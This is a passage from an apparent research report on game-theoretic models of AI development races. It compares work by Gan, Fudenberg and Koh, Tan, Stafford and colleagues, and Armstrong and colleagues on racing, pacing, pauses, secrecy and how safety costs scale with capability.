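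In a long race, teams also have time to respond to each other. Han and his co-authors include a conditional strategy, in which a team acts safely in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. A careless rival gains on such a team only once, so the strategy spreads at much lower levels of risk, from 25% upwards. In a short race the strategy makes no difference, because the careless team wins anyway.

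Between 25% and 50%, teams are then more careful than is best for their own earnings. The researchers conclude that a regulator of a long race may need to encourage risk-taking. Part of this result depends on a questionable entry in their payoff table. A conditional team that meets a careless one is itself careless in every round but the first, yet in the table only its rival runs a risk. If both ran it, the conditional strategy would spread only above 50%, exactly where safety becomes better for the teams. (This correction is original.)

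The paper's conclusion holds up better when someone checks on the teams. Suppose an unsafe team has a 50% chance in each round of being found out and losing its market for that round. By the paper's formulas, always-safe teams then take over however small the risk from unsafe development, even though unsafe teams would earn more as a group if that risk were below 33%. Calling this too much caution again depends on leaving out harm to everyone else.

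### Labs that choose their own pace

The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races. In Gan's model of racing labs, a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. Labs can also set their own pace rather than choose between two speeds, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

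Gan models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each of three labs chooses what share $x$ of its compute to put into capability research and keeps to it throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. With Gan's baseline numbers, his formula for the length of the takeoff period in months becomes

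$$T(x) = 12 \log_2\!\left(1 + 1.83\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\right).$$

A lab that puts 50% of its compute into research takes 18 months, and one that puts in 5% takes 33. Cutting the research share tenfold less than doubles the time because research has diminishing returns and compute keeps growing.

Whether the extra time makes development safer depends on where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes two sources, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes. Safety knowledge $K$ reduces both:

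$$\text{hazard per month} = (\text{state hazard} + \text{step hazard} \times \text{speed of progress}) \times e^{-K}.$$

In the baseline, $K$ grows by 0.086 a month. A month of safety research therefore cuts both hazards by about 8%, and a year cuts them by about 64%. A slower lab takes each step with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the systems it already has. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong that exposure.

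### The value of one more month

Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month: how much an extra month of delay reduces the total hazard of the takeoff period. When labs put half their compute into research, later arrival reduces the hazard by 0.108 through added knowledge and increases it by 0.026 through longer exposure. The value of a month is therefore about 0.083, after rounding. A total hazard of $H$ gives a probability of catastrophe of $1 - e^{-H}$, so one month of delay would lower that probability from 75% to about 73%. (The conversion is original.)

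A racing lab compares this benefit with what it gains by arriving a month earlier. Getting the payoff sooner makes it worth 0.25% more, and better odds of winning the prize add another 2.5%. The lab also counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if the total hazard falls by at least $3 \times 2.75\%$, or about 0.083. At a research share of 50%, the benefit equals this threshold, so the labs stay there.

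A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab changes the calculation. One of the labs gets the prize regardless, so the group gains no competitive advantage from speed, and it takes all of the danger into account. Each further month of delay benefits the group until a month reduces the hazard by only 0.0025.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
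| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest and the shared danger reinforce each other. If the labs stopped competing for the prize but still counted only a third of the danger, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If they kept competing but each counted all the danger from its own research, the probability would fall to 33%. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when Gan removes it first, but only 39% when he removes it after making each lab count all the danger from its own research. Attributing nearly all of the danger to the contest would therefore be misleading.

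A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule does. If it adopts the rule's research share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

If labs published every capability finding immediately, this would in theory work as well as the common rule, because each lab's research would advance all labs equally. Gan notes that in practice labs would publish late and leave out private research, and that publishing would also help foreign rivals.

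### When in the takeoff to lose the time

A 12-month delay can have different effects depending on when it occurs. In the table, spreading the delay throughout development leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe. In the experiment that Gan uses to set the value of safety research, labs stop capability work for the first 12 months, continue safety research at 5% of compute, and then follow the original schedule. This leaves a 40% probability. A pause at the beginning prolongs exposure only to the least capable systems, and what labs learn during it makes all later systems safer.

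How the lab uses its compute during the pause matters much more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a single lab that puts all its compute into safety first. Compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In Gan's scenario, such a policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, even though he assumes safety research is less productive than in the baseline. Customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years. This model again has a deadline instead of rivals, so a racing lab might not choose to pause.

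### A safety quota or a speed limit?

A regulator could leave the labs' pace alone and require more safety research. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe under racing from 75.0% to 53.6%. If the labs also keep to a common pace, the probability falls to 4.1%. Almost all of that improvement comes from the pace, since a common pace with a safety share of only 5% lowers the probability to 5.8%.

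The quota achieves less than it could because the labs respond by speeding up. Their research share rises from 50% to 75%, the most that the quota allows, which leaves nothing for customers. If the labs had kept research at 50%, the probability would have fallen to about 46% (an original calculation from Gan's formulas). The response is probably too strong to be realistic, because labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period. A real lab would have to give up revenue to speed up this much.

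Gan applies the comparison to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but sets no limit on speed. He concludes that it could reduce danger by improving safety work but would not slow the race. The model cannot show how well the audits would work.

### Which numbers are assumptions

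The 18 months under racing are not a prediction, because Gan built them into the baseline. The 69 months and the 6% do come out of the model, but they depend on what went in:

| Input | Baseline | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period and catastrophe probability at full speed | 18 months, 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability under strict government risk limits | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment; Gan treats the limits as a 12-month pause |
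| State hazard's share of the danger at full speed | Half | Assumed |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Prize's share of what the labs stand to gain | Half | Assumed |
| Growth of safety knowledge | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Decisiveness | A year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5 | Fitted to the 50% research share |

The growth of safety knowledge is probably the weakest of these, because it determines what any delay can achieve. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The baseline also assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every capability level. If researchers need to study advanced systems to learn how to control them, years spent with weaker ones would teach them less than the model implies.

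The common rule may not be best for society either, because it maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. Gan also counts danger only until the end of the takeoff period, assuming that a highly capable system still under control would help make its successors safe.

When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no level of decisiveness makes a 50% research share an equilibrium, because the same danger is concentrated in less time and a slower lab is exposed to more of it each month. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put half their compute into research does better either by almost stopping or by racing as fast as it can. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the problem arises within the range of those forecasts.

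The fit also fails if state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the danger, or if the probability of catastrophe would still be above about 49% with the 12-month pause. It fails for a different reason if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Slowing down then reduces the risk so little that labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest.

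Labs may still race despite these failures. When Gan keeps decisiveness at its baseline value and shortens the takeoff period to 9 or 12 months, the labs put the maximum of 95% into research. With less extreme changes, a common rule still helps, but by a different amount. For example, with a full-speed probability of 25%, the rule lowers the danger to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

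## What happens when developers can wait for safety to catch up?

A fixed delay takes the same time whatever happens during it. Developers can also decide from day to day whether to keep waiting, and change their plans when they learn something new or when a rival gains ground. Take the earlier race between two equal teams that each need two years on average for a breakthrough. A six-month test that team A always completes lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 39%. Now suppose A can see B's progress, B needs a few days to release its system after a breakthrough, and A cuts its test short when B has one. A then wins whenever it has the first breakthrough, so its chance of winning returns to 50%, and it still completes the test in 78% of those cases. (These are original calculations.)

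A lead gives a developer time for safety. The developer decides how much of that time to use based on what it expects its rival to do and whether existing systems stay dangerous while it waits. The labs in Gan's racing model can't adjust in this way because their research shares are fixed.

### Waiting for knowledge

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, modelled two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every round it has a fixed probability of moving up a level. It then has up to three options:

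- wait,
- deploy a weaker version that it understands well,
- deploy the most capable version its knowledge allows.

A state at level 1 has no weaker version to fall back on. An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster for both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. More capable versions are more likely to win, but a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge is also more likely to cause a disaster. If both states deploy in the same round, the one with the more capable version goes first, or either state with equal probability if the versions are equally capable. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any danger. The payoffs are each 1 lower than in Armstrong and colleagues' model: 0 for winning, $-e$ for losing and $-1$ for a disaster.

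Waiting is free in this model except that the rival may win in the meantime. Suppose both states are at level 2 and neither deploys. Each has an even chance of reaching level 3 first, so each expects to lose $e/2$. Let $a$ be the probability that an attempt with the weaker version ends the race, and $\delta_1$ the probability that it causes a disaster. One attempt removes the expected loss with probability $a$, so a state deploys early if

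$$\frac{ae}{2} > \delta_1.$$

With $a = 14\%$ and $\delta_1 = 1\%$, the states wait for full mastery only if enmity is below 0.14. (The derivation and the example are original, but the condition is the one Stafford and colleagues report.)

### When a laggard gambles

Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other is still at level 1. The laggard can match the capability of the leader's weaker version, but only by deploying at the limit of its own knowledge, which raises the probability of disaster to $\delta_0$. If it waits, it will probably lose. It therefore takes that risk when $ae$ is greater than roughly $\delta_0$, which requires both strong enmity and a technology that gives it a real chance of winning.

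The table uses values from an illustration in Stafford and colleagues: $\delta_0 = 11\%$, $\delta_1 = 1\%$ and a 1% chance per round of learning more. The value $a = 14\%$ was chosen for this report, and the resulting probabilities of disaster were calculated for it.

| Enmity | One state is behind | Both states are at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 7% |

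At an enmity of 0.6, the laggard holds back and the leader deploys its safer version. The race is very slightly more dangerous if the laggard catches up, because both states then deploy before they have mastered the technology. At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard gambles, and each of its attempts is eleven times as likely to cause a disaster as one of the leader's. If it caught up, it could compete just as well with the safer version, and the danger would fall by more than four-fifths. The laggard switches from holding back to gambling at an enmity of about 0.79. If $a$ were only 11.5%, it would gamble only when enmity was almost at its maximum.

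In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, by contrast, a smaller lead always means more danger, because the leader has less capability to spare for safety. The results differ because in the newer model, a laggard that catches up also learns how to deploy more safely. The newer model's result would therefore not apply to a state that stole a rival's system without learning how to control it.

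Stafford and colleagues suggest that when the laggard is capable and hostile, outsiders could make the race safer by helping it catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against treating this as general advice and think reducing enmity may be better, since higher enmity never lowers the danger in their model. They also find that making the riskiest version safer can raise the overall danger. All these results describe the least dangerous equilibrium, so real rivals could do worse.

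### A moving safety threshold

The states in that model choose when to deploy, but not how fast they learn. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can control how fast they develop AI. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to pace frontier development. They ask when profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention.

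Each firm chooses a speed $v$ between 0 and 1 at every moment. Its capability $c$ is the sum of its past progress, so one unit is a year of work at full speed. A safety threshold $X$ rises at a constant rate $g$, which is less than 1. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold:

$$y = \max(c_A, c_B) - X, \qquad \lambda(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y \le 0, \\ \lambda_0 + \phi(y) & \text{if } y > 0. \end{cases}$$

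Here $\lambda$ is the hazard rate of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. It can jump by $\lambda_0$ as soon as the leader crosses the threshold. The function $\phi$ starts at zero and rises with distance at a constant or decreasing rate.

Before a disaster, firm A earns profits at the rate $\exp(\alpha c_A - \beta c_B)$, with $\alpha > \beta > 0$. Its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but both firms gain if they advance together. With a discount rate $\rho$, its expected payoff is

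$$U_A = \int_0^\infty \exp\!\left(-\rho t - \int_0^t \lambda(y_u)\,du\right) e^{\alpha c_A - \beta c_B}\,dt.$$

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under racing, a firm always develops at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are tied race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed $g$. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them, but if they are too far above it, they race. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses its best response, which may be to slow down at once, to race a little further and then pause, or never to stop.

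### Racing, pacing or both

The simplest case is a constant hazard $\lambda_0$ above the threshold. For two firms that start level on the threshold, with their initial profits set at 1 a year, the payoffs are

$$\text{both pace: } \frac{1}{\rho - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad \text{both race: } \frac{1}{\rho - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda_0}.$$

Pacing pays better than racing if $\lambda_0$ exceeds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the extra profit growth the two firms would get if both raced. Below this cutoff, a mutual slowdown cannot last because either firm would abandon it.

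A firm whose rival always races faces a different choice. If it is ahead and at the threshold, it can avoid danger for a while by slowing to $g$, but this costs it $(1-g)\alpha$ in profit growth because its rival advances at full speed regardless. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until $\lambda_0$ exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.3$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year. (The values and payoffs in the table are original.)

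| Hazard above the threshold | Payoff if both pace | Payoff if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.00 | 4.35 | Racing only |
| 7% a year | 4.00 | 3.70 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% a year | 4.00 | 3.13 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. If they are level and only one slows, the other still determines the hazard. A leader may not gain from pacing either. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout.

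This middle region has width $(1-g)\beta$, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. Which equilibrium the firms reach depends on their expectations. The firms can sustain pacing if both know that any departure from it will start a permanent race.

The "low" hazard in the top row is low only compared with the profits at stake. Two firms that race at a hazard of 3% a year have a 26% chance of disaster within ten years, and disaster is eventually certain. They accept this because they discount the future heavily and count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

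Cooperation between firms doesn't guarantee safety either. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can do better by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing, if profits grow fast enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard.

### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, both cutoffs fall to zero as $g$ approaches 1, so racing stops being an equilibrium once safety progress is fast enough.

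This changes if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance. If $g = 0.99$, firms that race move only 0.01 units a year away from the threshold. They gain very little from racing but also face very little danger until the distant future, which they discount. As $g$ gets closer to 1, the gain and the danger shrink in proportion, so the comparison between them hardly changes.

Let the hazard be $\kappa y$. As $g$ approaches 1, the conditions become

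$$\text{pacing is an equilibrium: } \kappa \ge (\alpha-\beta)(\rho-\alpha+\beta), \qquad \text{racing is an equilibrium: } \kappa \le \alpha(\rho-\alpha+\beta).$$

With the values above, the limits are 0.02 and 0.04. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium at any $g$ below 1 if each extra year of work beyond the threshold adds less than four percentage points to the annual hazard. (Fudenberg and Koh prove that the limits are positive; the formulas and numbers are this report's own.) Better safety research could make such a race much less dangerous without giving either firm a reason to leave it.

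### How secrecy uses up the time to respond

Secrecy makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm learns too late that its rival has resumed racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag $L$, until it deploys a system. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ during the lag, and its rival can't catch up, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

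In the example with a hazard of 7% a year, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is shorter than about two years. At 5.5%, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is five months. Above 10%, pacing is sustainable at any lag, because a firm would avoid the danger even if its rival never punished it. These figures are original calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an independent evaluator inside each company could shorten the lag by reporting on systems before deployment.

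In this extension, they assume that a hidden system creates no danger until the firm deploys it. This is a strong assumption. The report they cite from the evaluation organisation METR on the gap between internal and public models is about risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

Faster detection doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm may suspect that its rival might never stop. A firm can stop at once and hope its rival follows, or keep going until it confirms that the rival has stopped. Faster detection shortens the wait for confirmation, which makes waiting more attractive. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and further improvement restores it. If detection is very slow, endless racing can be an equilibrium even though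 both firms would prefer to stop together.

### The fear of coming second

A higher hazard encourages restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. However, Tan (2026) finds in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that making the disaster worse does not discourage early deployment.

Tan assumes that safety depends only on how long developers have been researching it. After time $w$, the probability that a system is safe is

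$$s = 1 - e^{-\ell w},$$

where $\ell$ is the learning rate. With $\ell = 1$ per year, a system is 63% safe after one year and 86% safe after two. This is close to Gan's baseline, in which a year of safety research removes about 64% of the hazard. Both developers in Tan's model learn at the same rate, whatever they spend and however capable their systems are.

The first developer to deploy pays a cost $I$ and wins a prize $V$ if its system is safe. An unsafe system costs each developer $d$. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

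$$\text{first: } sV - (1-s)d - I, \qquad \text{second: } -(1-s)d.$$

A developer faces the same expected loss from disaster whether or not it goes first, so that loss doesn't affect the choice. Going first is better whenever $V > I/s$, however large $d$ is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if $V > (I + (1-s)d)/s$. Tan calls the range of $V$ between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because developers there deploy even though they expect a net loss.

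Suppose, using numbers chosen for this report, that $s = 0.5$, $I = 1$ and $d = 10$. Developers want to go first if the prize exceeds 2, but deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 12. With a prize of 10, the first developer expects to lose 1 and the second expects to lose 5. Raising $d$ to 100 raises the upper threshold to 102 but leaves the lower one at 2. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

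A developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. In this example, if it expects its own system to be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, it would rather go first for any prize above zero, not only for a prize worth more than 2. Greater fear of disaster then speeds up the race.

### When the disaster cancels and when it doesn't

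Tan's comparison assumes that if one developer waits, the other deploys immediately, with the same probability of disaster. Waiting then has no value because nobody has time to learn anything. Tan doesn't calculate how long a developer should wait, and leaves the value of being able to wait to future work.

The result changes if the rival isn't ready yet. Suppose it still needs a breakthrough, which arrives at a hazard rate $h$, and ignore the cost $I$. If a developer waits for a short time $dt$, safety research raises its expected payoff by $\ell(1-s)(V+d)\,dt$. The rival may deploy first with an equally safe system, at an expected cost of $h s V\,dt$. The disaster cancels from that cost, as Tan says, but it remains in the benefit of waiting. The developer therefore waits until

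$$s = \frac{\ell(V+d)}{\ell(V+d) + hV}.$$

With $\ell = h$, developers deploy at a safety level of 50% if a disaster would lose them only the prize. They wait for 67% if they would also lose an amount equal to the prize's value, and 91% if they would also lose nine times that amount. (This extension is original to this report.) A worse disaster does make them more careful, as long as they have some time before the rival is ready.

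They may also be careful when both are ready, if each expects the other to hold back. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his own starts with a rival that is already accelerating. The models thus differ on whether a developer's restraint can still influence its rival. If it can, the size of the disaster affects whether developers are careful.

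Tan accepts that a verified lead can make waiting worthwhile again. If monitoring shows that a rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader can judge its system on its merits. With $\ell = 1$, a developer that would otherwise deploy at a safety level of 50% could use a one-year lead to reach 82%, or a two-year lead to reach 93% (original calculations). But monitoring also lets the laggard see when the leader is almost ready, and Tan expects that the laggard might then rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends sharing the prize as well. In the example with $d = 10$, promising the loser 5/11 of the prize (about 45.5%) would raise the threshold value for rushing from 2 to 22, at which the two developers together break even.

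### Does the danger stop during a pause?

A lead is worth more to safety if waiting is itself safe. The models make different assumptions about this:

| Model | What happens to the danger while developers wait |
|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | There is none unless a state deploys |
| Tan | There is none until a developer deploys |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | It ends once both firms have stopped |
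| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | It continues until safety catches up with the leader |
| Gan | Existing systems stay dangerous, but less so as safety knowledge grows |

If the danger comes only from deployment, a developer can build the most capable system it can and then hold it back for as long as its lead allows. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that plan may fail. A firm that is $y$ units above the threshold has to pause for $y/g$ years before it is safe, and it faces the hazard throughout. With a hazard of 7% a year and the values used earlier, level firms will pause only if they are less than about four months of full-speed work above the threshold. Beyond that, the wait costs them so much in lost growth and danger that they prefer to race forever. (The figure is an original calculation.)

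A leader that is still on the threshold can make its lead last longer by slowing down instead of stopping. If it is one year of work ahead and stops, its rival catches up in a year. If it continues at the speed of safety progress, its lead lasts $1/(1-g)$ years, or two years when $g = 0.5$, and its own system poses no danger.

These models also assume that safety knowledge grows while developers wait. Gan's study of risk ceilings includes a pause in which a lab uses all its compute to serve customers and none for safety research. In the same study, a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had halted frontier development. A leader that paused in this way could use up its whole lead without doing any safety research of its own.

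## Does it matter whether the cost is a fixed amount or a share of capability?

A safety measure that lowers a weak team's performance by 0.2 units might lower the performance of a team ten times as capable by the same 0.2 units, or by the same share, which would be 2 units. Modellers have to choose between these assumptions, and the choice affects their predictions about safety as AI becomes more capable.

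### How the tax grows with capability

Performance is additive if each unit of safety costs a fixed amount, and multiplicative if each unit costs a fixed share of the team's capability:

$$\text{additive: } p = c - ts, \qquad \text{multiplicative: } p = c\,(1 - ts).$$

Both are special cases of $p = c - t c^{\gamma} s$, with $\gamma = 0$ for additive and $\gamma = 1$ for multiplicative performance. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the tax grows faster than capability. The table shows how much of its capability a team loses by choosing full safety when $t = 0.2$. (Unless a sentence credits them to a source, the formulas and numbers in this section are original calculations.)

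| Form of the tax | Loss at $c = 1$ | Loss at $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20% | 2% |
| Multiplicative | 20% | 20% |
| Faster than capability ($\gamma = 1.5$) | 20% | 63% |

Models that offer only a safe and an unsafe option often use a proportional tax, which means that the safe option reduces performance by a constant fraction. In *To regulate or not*, safe teams move at speed 1 and unsafe ones at speed $v$, so safety reduces a team's speed by a fraction $1 - 1/v$, or a third when $v = 1.5$. That fraction is also the risk above which the teams in a short race earn more if all of them are safe. If safety reduces every team's earnings by a third, and unsafe teams lose everything with probability $r$, then safety is better for the group when $r$ is above one third. With a fixed cost, this threshold would depend on how much the teams earn. For a cost of 1, it would be 50% if unsafe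 teams earn 2 each and 5% if they earn 20.

The forum post *safety tax functions* explains why different safety problems might lead to different forms. Some problems are "once-and-done". Builders who learned to use fire-resistant materials could use them in much larger buildings too, so the cost of finding the solution stopped growing. Computer security is an ongoing problem, because advances in the underlying infrastructure create new ways to attack it and defenders have to keep spending. The post measures both safety and capability by the total investment in them, so a constant safety tax of 10% means spending a tenth as much on safety as on capability. It predicts that the typical tax will rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. A single value of $\gamma$ could describe only part of that path.

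A proportional tax can also be small if a developer pays it on only some of its work. *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, another forum post, suggests reserving expensive, very safe agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, using it for 1% of tasks raises the total bill by 9%. If a more capable system were used for riskier work and 10% of its tasks needed the expensive agent, the bill would rise by 90%. The tax would then grow faster than capability, even though the price of using the safe agent for each task had not changed.

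### The same race under both forms

We can compare the two forms by changing only the performance formula in the subtraction model's race where nobody knows any team's capability. Here $\mu$ is the highest possible capability, and $t$ is separate.

With additive performance, cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's performance by $t\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, so the original derivation now gives

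$$s = \frac{\mu}{t\,e\,n}.$$

With multiplicative performance, the same cut raises performance by a fraction $t\varepsilon/(1-ts)$. A team with capability $c$ wins with probability $(c/\mu)^{n-1}$, so raising its performance by a small fraction raises its chance of winning by $n-1$ times that fraction. Before the cut, its chance was $1/n$ on average. As in the original model, winning is worth $se$ more than losing and the cut costs $\varepsilon/n$ in added risk, so the gain and the loss are equal when

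$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{t\varepsilon}{1-ts}\cdot se = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{1}{t\,\bigl(1+e(n-1)\bigr)}.$$

Both formulas have a ceiling of 1. With $t = 1$, they give these safety levels:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | $\mu$ | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
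| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/5 | 1/3 |

The additive and multiplicative forms give the same safety level for any number of teams when $e = \mu = 1$. Doubling $\mu$ from there doubles the safety level in the additive form but doesn't change it in the multiplicative form. A modeller who tried only $e = \mu = 1$ would miss this difference.

The difference comes from how much performance strong teams gain by cutting safety. When $\mu$ doubles, the typical gap between two teams also doubles. Under the additive form, dropping a precaution gains as much performance as before, so it closes a smaller share of the gap. Under the multiplicative form, the gain doubles too, so it closes the same share.

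Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a higher $\mu$ reduces risk "in every situation". This is true of the situations they study, but in all of them the cost of safety is subtracted from capability. They describe a high $\mu$ as a case in which a team gains very little by skimping on precautions, but under the multiplicative form that gain depends only on $t$. Their advice to look for technologies with little return to risk-taking still holds, because a lower $t$ means more safety under both forms. However, larger differences in capability don't reduce risk by themselves under the multiplicative form.

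### When every team improves

The multiplicative result does not mean that differences in capability are irrelevant. What counts is how large they are relative to the teams' capability. If two teams' capabilities fall between $a$ and $b$, instead of between 0 and $\mu$, their safety levels are

$$\text{additive: } \frac{b-a}{2te}, \qquad \text{multiplicative: } \frac{1}{t\left(1 + e\,\frac{a+b}{b-a}\right)}.$$

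With $e = t = 1$:

| Range of capability | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 to 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 to 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 to 11 | 50% | 4.5% |
| 10 to 20 | 100% | 25% |

Suppose the whole field advances by 10 units, so that teams' capabilities range from 10 to 11 instead of from 0 to 1. An additive model predicts no change in safety, because the gaps between teams and the gain from cutting safety stay the same. A multiplicative model predicts that teams will abandon almost all their precautions, because they are now nearly level in relative terms and giving up a few percent of capability is enough to lose the race.

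If all capabilities instead double, from 10–11 to 20–22, the additive model predicts full safety and the multiplicative model predicts no change. A forecast that a race will become safer or more dangerous as AI improves therefore depends on how the tax grows and on whether the teams' leads over one another grow in proportion to their capability. Armstrong and colleagues assume an answer to both questions.

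### The information hazard

In the subtraction model, teams are never worse off for not knowing where they stand. This result also depends on the form.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With additive performance, strong teams choose more safety than weak ones, because a precaution costs every team the same amount. With multiplicative performance, a strong team pays more for each precaution. The extra cost exactly cancels its advantage when capabilities start from zero, and every team chooses

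$$s = \frac{1}{t\,\bigl(1+e(n-1)\bigr)}$$

whatever its capability. This is the same safety level as when the teams know nothing, so learning its own capability doesn't change what a team does.

In the subtraction model, when teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is large, extra teams can make the race safer by making a weak and reckless winner less likely. With multiplicative performance, weak teams are no more reckless than strong ones, so extra teams never reduce the danger.

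If every team knows every capability, what counts is the ratio $\rho$ of the second-best team's capability to the best team's. By the same argument as in the subtraction model, the leader can raise its safety to

$$s_A = \frac{1-\rho}{t\,\bigl(1-(1-e)\rho\bigr)},$$

again with a ceiling of 1. For A and B, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 0.5, $\rho$ is 0.8. With $t = 1$, A's safety level is 1/3 instead of the 0.6 it can afford under subtraction. B chooses 1/6, and both perform at 1.0.

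The next table compares the probability of disaster under the two forms, with $\mu = t = 1$.

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Form | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Additive | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | Multiplicative | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | Additive | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | Multiplicative | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Additive | 0% | 56% | 42% |
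| 2 | 0.5 | Multiplicative | 33% | 33% | 39% |

Under the multiplicative form, information doesn't change the average danger at maximum enmity. Public knowledge leads close rivals to take more risks and distant ones to take fewer, and the two effects cancel. At an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge adds a little danger, but much less than in the subtraction model. An argument for secrecy that relies on Armstrong and colleagues' model therefore also assumes that safety costs every team the same amount.

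### Different formulas for the same race

Models that look different can describe the same tax. For example, suppose a team with a fixed budget spends a share $s$ of it on safety, reaches a safety level of $s$, and produces capability in proportion to the rest. Its performance is then $c(1-s)$, which is a multiplicative tax with $t = 1$.

A budget can also produce an additive tax. Suppose full safety takes 30 units of compute regardless of the lab's size, and half of that work gives a safety level of one half. A lab with 100 units of compute gives up 30% of its performance for full safety, and one with 1,000 units gives up 3%. The form of the tax under a budget therefore depends on whether safety takes a fixed amount of work or a fixed share of the lab's effort.

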